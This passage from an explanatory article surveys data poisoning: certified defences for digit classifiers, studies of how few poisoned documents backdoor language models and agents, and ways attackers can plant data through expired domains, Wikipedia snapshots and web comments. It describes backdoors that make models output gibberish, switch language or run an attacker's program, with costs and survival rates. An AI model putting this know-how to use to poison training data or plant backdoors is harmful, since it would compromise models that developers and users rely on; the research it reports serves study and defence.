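The table also shows why ordinary sampling would not work. Certifying 520 flips, or 4% of the digits, at q = 0.45 requires that at most one vote in about 4.6 billion go against the winner, and nobody can train enough classifiers to establish that.

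Rosenfeld and colleagues get around the problem by choosing a very simple classifier. They code the label "7" as 1 and the label "1" as 0, and fit the labels by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between labels and predictions. The score of a test image is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

score = Σ αᵢ yᵢ,

and the prediction is "7" if the score is at least ½. The weights αᵢ depend on the images and not on their labels, so the researchers can calculate them in advance. With random flips, the score becomes a sum of independent random terms. A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits how often such a sum can fall on the wrong side of ½, and this gives a safe estimate of p without any sampling. The resulting certificate holds with certainty.

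Least squares on raw pixels would classify poorly, so they first trained a small neural network on the other eight digits and used it to turn each image into 50 features. Flipping the labels of 1s and 7s cannot affect these features. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who could poison the feature network's training data.

The certified accuracy on 1s and 7s is 75% against an attacker who flips 4% of the labels. At that budget, an undefended neural network does worse than random guessing if the attacker may choose a different set of flips for each test image. The defence lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks, from 99.1% for the undefended classifier to 94.5%, which means roughly six times as many mistakes.

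The same paper suggests that the guarantee is not far below what the classifier can withstand, because attacks against the defence came reasonably close to the certified limit. A tighter calculation, which needs more computation, could certify about twice as many flips from the same estimate of p.

### Following a network through its training

Voting and smoothing both replace the model a developer would otherwise use. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) instead analyses a single neural network trained by gradient descent. Like Antidote, it uses ranges, but its ranges cover pixels, weights and gradients.

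Before training, every weight has a definite value and every pixel has a small range that contains all the values the attacker could give it. At each training step, the method computes ranges for each layer's output, the loss, the gradient and the updated weights, in that order. The final weight ranges contain every network that a permitted attack could produce, along with many that no attack could produce. If all of these networks give a test image its correct label, the image counts towards the certified accuracy.

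Interval arithmetic tends to widen the ranges too quickly. For example, suppose a single weight w lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the loss is ½(w − 1)², whose gradient is w − 1. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent replaces w by w − 0.5(w − 1), which equals 0.5w + 0.5. The true range after the step is 0.95 to 1.05, half as wide as before. Interval arithmetic instead calculates a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the gradient and subtracts half of it from w as if the two were unrelated. This gives 0.85 to 1.15, which is wider than the original range, and each further step adds to the excess.

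Lorenz and colleagues showed that the ranges start to diverge as soon as they contain the best weights. Shorter training therefore gives tighter guarantees but gives the network less time to learn. The researchers obtained higher certified accuracy when they started from a network already trained on 100 clean images than when they started from random weights.

On the 1-versus-7 task, a network trained from random weights had a certified accuracy of 60% against an attacker who could change every pixel of every training image and of the test image by at most 0.0001. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 1, this is about a fortieth of one of MNIST's 255 steps, so rounding would erase the change in a stored image. The result shows that the calculation is possible for a network, but it offers little practical protection.

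### Comparing the certificates

The table below lists the results for 1s and 7s. The percentages alone don't rank the results fairly, because the attackers differ greatly in what they can do.

| Method | Model | What the attacker may do | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drews and colleagues | One decision tree of depth 2 | Have planted points in the observed training set | 64 points (0.5%) | 38 of 100 predictions proved unchanged |
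| Jia and colleagues | Vote of 1,000 networks, each trained on 50 draws | Modify, delete or insert any training points | 50 points (0.4%) | 96.95% certified accuracy, with 99.9% confidence |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Smoothed least-squares classifier | Flip training labels | About 520 labels (4%) | 75% certified accuracy |
| Lorenz and colleagues | One neural network | Change all pixels of all training images and the test image | 0.0001 per pixel | 60% certified accuracy |
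| Always answer "1" | None | Anything | Unlimited | 52.5% certified accuracy |

A flipped label is one kind of modified point, so the bagging certificate also covers any 50 flips. The smoothing certificate covers about ten times as many flips, but no altered or inserted images.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues adapted smoothing to attackers who may change whole images, and reported a certified accuracy of 0% for 50 changed images. This is consistent with the 75% in the table because their version counts changes to individual values. Each image has 784 pixels and a label, so the method would have to withstand 39,250 changes to cover 50 images.

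Bagging and Antidote are easier to compare because the bagging certificate covers deletion. If up to 50 of the observed points may be malicious, deleting the malicious ones recovers the clean set. At a slightly smaller budget, bagging certifies nearly all the images while Antidote certifies 38%. But Antidote's proofs apply to a standard decision tree that someone might already be using, while a developer who wants bagging's stronger guarantee has to train and store 1,000 networks.

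The small pixel changes in FullCert have no equivalent in the other rows. Lorenz and colleagues tried to compare their method with BagFlip, a voting method that covers a limited number of flipped pixels or labels per image. They found that each method did well against the kind of attacker it was designed for and poorly against the other kind, and concluded that a direct comparison was impossible.

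Pointwise guarantees also cover smaller attacker budgets than the earlier bound on the average loss. That bound limited the error to 7% with 3,902 added points, but it relied on two approximations and a filter that knew the true class centres. Bagging needs no such filter and limits the error to about 3%, but only for 50 poisoned points.

### Recent work on ordinary training

Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training extends the interval method to attackers who alter only some of the training points or insert arbitrary ones. An arbitrary point could produce an enormous gradient, so for attackers who insert points, the training algorithm has to clip gradients, a common technique that shrinks any gradient above a fixed limit. Clipping caps how far one inserted point can move the weights in a single step.

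The budget in this method is the number of poisoned points in each *batch*, the group of examples that the algorithm uses for one step. If the attacker has n poisoned points in total, no batch can contain more than n of them, so a guarantee for n per batch also covers a total of n. The guarantee is pessimistic in that case, because it allows for n poisoned points in every batch.

The method is also pessimistic because it assumes, for each weight separately, that the attacker picked the n points that move that weight the most. Suppose one training image could move only the first weight and another only the second. An attacker who controls one image can move only one of the weights, but the calculation allows for both moves at once. With thousands of weights and many steps, the ranges can become far too wide. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the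 data than developers would normally choose. The guarantees are also weaker for tasks with many classes than for tasks with two.

In a comparison on all ten digits, with an attacker who flips labels, Abstract Gradient Training certified more than randomized smoothing only when the attacker flipped few labels. It never certified more than *deep partition aggregation*, a voting method by Levine and Feizi that trains models on separate groups of data, as in the nine-group example above. But the voting method used 3,000 models, while Abstract Gradient Training analyses one network and typically takes less than twice as long as normal training.

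In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues replaced the separate ranges with more precise descriptions. One is a polytope, a region with flat sides that can represent how weights depend on each other. In the earlier example with two images, it could rule out both moves happening together. The tightest limits come from describing the whole calculation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Such problems are NP-hard, so this method is practical only for small networks and short training runs. They describe guarantees against changes in training data as under-explored compared with guarantees against altered inputs.

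It also suggests combining the two approaches. Voting methods assume that a single poisoned image gives the attacker control of a model's vote. If Abstract Gradient Training could prove that some models would keep their votes despite a few poisoned images, the attacker would need more images to overturn the majority.

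## How many points are needed at scale, and how many can be planted

Most attacks on the digits had budgets set as a percentage of the training data, often 3%. On the 1-versus-7 task, that is 390 images. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 3% would be 7.8 billion tokens, or more than four million documents of typical length. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the data, most attacks would be impractical because modern training sets are so large.

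### One per cent of datasets of different sizes

Lu and colleagues found that a fixed 3% of poison did less damage to the digit classifier as the training set grew. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested how dataset size affects four targeted or backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images at every size, from 5 out of 500 to 500 out of 50,000.

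*Feature collision* changes images until a network's internal description of them nearly matches that of one target image. *Convex polytope* changes several images so that their internal descriptions surround the target's. The *clean-label backdoor* distorts correctly labelled images and adds a visible patch, which later serves as the trigger. The *hidden-trigger backdoor* makes the internal descriptions of images resemble those of patched images, without showing the patch. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each attack succeeded.

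| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 76 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 88 | 76 | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 10 | 4 | 92 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26 | 50 | 56 | 53 |

Every row would be flat if success depended only on the percentage of poisoned images, and would rise if it depended only on their number. The clean-label backdoor comes closest to depending only on number, with almost no success up to 200 poisoned images, 30% at 300 and 68% at 400. Convex polytope became less successful as the number rose. The defender in that experiment retrained only the network's last layer, a linear classifier, so the clean images may have outweighed the poison as they did with the digits. But the defender also retrained only the last layer in the hidden-trigger experiment, and that attack became stronger.

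Each attack ran in a set-up modelled on its original paper, with its own network and training method. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all four in the same set-up, no attack succeeded more than 33% of the time at any dataset size, and the clean-label backdoor never exceeded 5%. The backdoor's jump to 92% therefore depended on the training method as well as the number of images. They concluded that the percentage of images poisoned is not enough to compare attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

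### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the number directly on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. Every training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

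The backdoor was simple and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and is very high for random text. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

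With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share falls more than twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the backdoor worked about equally well throughout and appeared at a similar point in training. Halfway through, for instance, every model had trained on about half of its poisoned documents, but the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

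To check that the result was not limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a public family of models with saved intermediate versions. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

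The one exception was that the attack required more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so putting many examples in one step partly wastes them.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after its main training (pretraining), using a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work.

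They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. They summarised these results with a fitted formula,

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

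where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a dataset of 100,000 needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. Its absolute numbers are less reliable. It predicts 80% success with 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset, fewer than the experiments required. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the data as well.

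The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, made a bigger difference. On the dataset of 1,000, lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An outside attacker would not normally know the learning rate, and so can't be sure how many examples are needed, even where that number is nearly independent of the dataset's size.

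### What the 250 documents do not establish

The gibberish backdoor is one of the simplest possible. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers makes sense only after a model has been trained to refuse. Their largest model is also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody has published the same experiment on models of that size.

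It is also uncertain whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a developer's training. In the German experiments, Souly and colleagues tried simulated safety training, with German questions answered in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia a similar treatment reduced it almost to zero. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted may not train against it. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic training from start to finish.

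### A harder backdoor needs far more

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a test of that kind in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their target was an agent that carries out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make it download and run the attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The trigger was either a string that does not occur in normal text or an ordinary-looking type of file path that could occur in a user's own request.

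The table gives the success rate after all the clean training. A test prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 250 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% | Not run |
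| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 2,500 | Not run | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% | Not run |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | Not run | 0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | Not run |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | Not run |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 (0.1%) | 10.5% | 92.7% |

So 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked reliably only with about 2,000 times as many, and only with the ordinary trigger. But the two studies differ in several ways. Hu and colleagues wanted a more complicated behaviour, and they measured it after clean training, which Souly and colleagues' gibberish models never had.

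The results with 50,000 documents are only weak evidence that a larger clean dataset dilutes the poison. The success rate was 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion one, but each figure comes from a single run, and this attack varies a lot between runs. In three runs of the 4-billion model with 0.1% poison and the rare trigger, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The effect of model size is clearer. When models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose with the number of parameters, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

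*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning. It describes 161 runs that tried to plant a hidden tool-use backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750, although 750 examples made up 49% of the smallest mixture in which they appeared. With about 1,000 or more, it took hold in many runs. The clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the runs tested dilution over a much narrower range than the hundredfold one used by Souly and colleagues.

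The share of poisoned examples still mattered because, without enough clean examples, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which makes the backdoor easy to detect.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they took 500 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch in a corner of each, and labelled them all "7". They trained a small network on these images together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network then classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network still almost never classified unpatched test digits as 7s.

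Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large weights. In the poisoned images, the shapes 0 to 4 and the patch always occur together, so either could account for the label "7". If the shape is three times as strong a signal as the patch, the fit with the smallest weights attributes 90% of the label to the shape and 10% to the patch. Once the training set also contains the same shapes without the patch and with other labels, the shape no longer predicts "7", so the patch has to account for the whole label.

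Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested under other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. When they instead used twenty times as many poisoned lists and no ordinary ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

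The effect required clean examples that resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data did not produce it on its own. It also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In an experiment with another model, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same reduced the rate of the planted behaviour from 77.3% to 7.7%.

This is a problem for a defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone. The batch may look harmless in that test and still create a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset.

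### Why the digits resisted and the language models did not

An indiscriminate attack has to outweigh the plentiful evidence in the clean data. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a poisoned point had to pull as hard as all 100 clean points together, so with 1,000 clean points it would have to pull ten times as hard. The pixel limits cap the pull of a single digit image at 28, so the attacker needs more images as the clean set grows.

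A backdoor teaches a rule about inputs that hardly ever occur in the clean data, so little in the data contradicts it. A small SVM example shows the difference. Suppose C = 1, and the SVM gives a certain 7 a score of 2. One corner pixel is blank in every clean image, so its weight v starts at zero. The attacker adds n copies of the 7 with that pixel fully inked and the label "1". If the other weights stay fixed, training chooses the v that minimises

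½v² + n · max(0, 3 + v).

One copy sets v to −1, which lowers the score of the marked 7 from 2 to 1. Two copies lower it to 0. Three lower it to −1, and the SVM then classifies the marked 7 as a 1. The number of clean images does not appear in the formula. Unmarked 7s keep their score of 2, and the test error on clean digits does not change.

The result depends on C staying fixed as the dataset grows. Koh and colleagues instead fixed λ at 0.01, which makes the penalty on large weights grow in proportion to the amount of data. Moving the score by the same three points would then take about 400 poisoned images in the full 1-versus-7 training set, and ten times as many in a set ten times as large. Whether the number needed stays constant therefore depends on how strongly training pushes weights back towards zero when they don't help fit the clean data. In the Pythia experiments, the German backdoor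 also weakened slowly as the model continued training on clean text.

For general damage to language models, the poisoned share of the training data remains a natural measure of an attack's size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the rise in perplexity on clean text to the poisoned fraction of the training tokens. The exponent in this relationship changes with the model and the length of training, so the same percentage of poison does not always do the same harm.

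The digit results are compatible with the 250-document result because they measure overall accuracy, whereas the 250 documents planted a backdoor. An SVM that loses only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy to 3% poison may still be easy to backdoor. The 250 documents made the models write gibberish after one specific phrase, but there is no evidence that so few could make a model worse in general.

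### Buying a place in an image dataset

None of these experiments shows that an attacker could get poisoned points into someone's training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied that step for large public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains on those lists have since expired. Anyone who buys one controls the images that later users download from it, but not the captions.

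In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues checked the prices of domains for sale and found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year in 2023. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%. Older datasets had a larger share of images on expired domains, such as 6.5% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces.

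An attacker benefits from controlling old addresses only if people still download from them. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message to avoid poisoning anything. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads of these datasets that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested whether such a small share could do harm. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images with text. The attack succeeded in 60% of cases when the aim was to make the model misclassify a chosen image, and in more than 90% when the aim was to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent. The researchers selected images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. An attacker with $60 could have controlled about 40 times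 as many images, but not necessarily ones with suitable captions.

Dataset maintainers can prevent this attack by publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, so that users can detect replaced images. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets adopted such checks. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared lacked them.

Text collections have a related weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a copy made before the vandalism is undone preserves it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way.

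An ordinary website owner can plant much less data. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). In a dataset with 1,000 classes, even an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the data, far below the 1% that is common in poisoning experiments.

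### How much planted text survives

Language-model developers filter web text heavily before training, so a planted passage may never reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often it would. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages, and followed such comments through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data:

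- Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had a comment section.
- When the researchers inserted test comments into saved copies of these pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text.
- Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13% (the paper's introduction reports 0.15%). At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 of them into the training data. If every suitable page carried a planted comment, the affected pages would outnumber the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3, which make up 0.067% of its documents.

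The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection and moderators would stop some comments. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones. The same method suggests that attackers cannot use online advertisements to plant text, because the crawler does not save the advertisements' content in its text.

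The 0.13% and the 250 documents come from different kinds of text, so they can't be combined to conclude that 190,000 comments are enough for a backdoor. The test comments were short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish, which quality filters are designed to remove. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed the gibberish attack, while about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning.

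Planted claims influenced small models. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one car maker over another. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After ordinary instruction training on clean data, the difference from an unpoisoned model shrank to 2.3 percentage points. With a hundred times as much poison, the difference after this training was only 2.6 points.

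### Attacks outside the laboratory

In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to poison Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google could see the attempts in its records of user reports, but not how much damage they did. Biggio and colleagues had pointed out earlier that an attacker usually cannot choose the labels of poisoned emails, but an attacker with enough mail accounts can.

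Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison web-scale datasets. They searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. The search covered only this method of attack, and it could have missed replacement images that closely resembled the originals.

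Even so, the 28 organisations in a 2020 survey cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues were more afraid of data poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. The survey did not count incidents, and some backdoors may have gone unnoticed.
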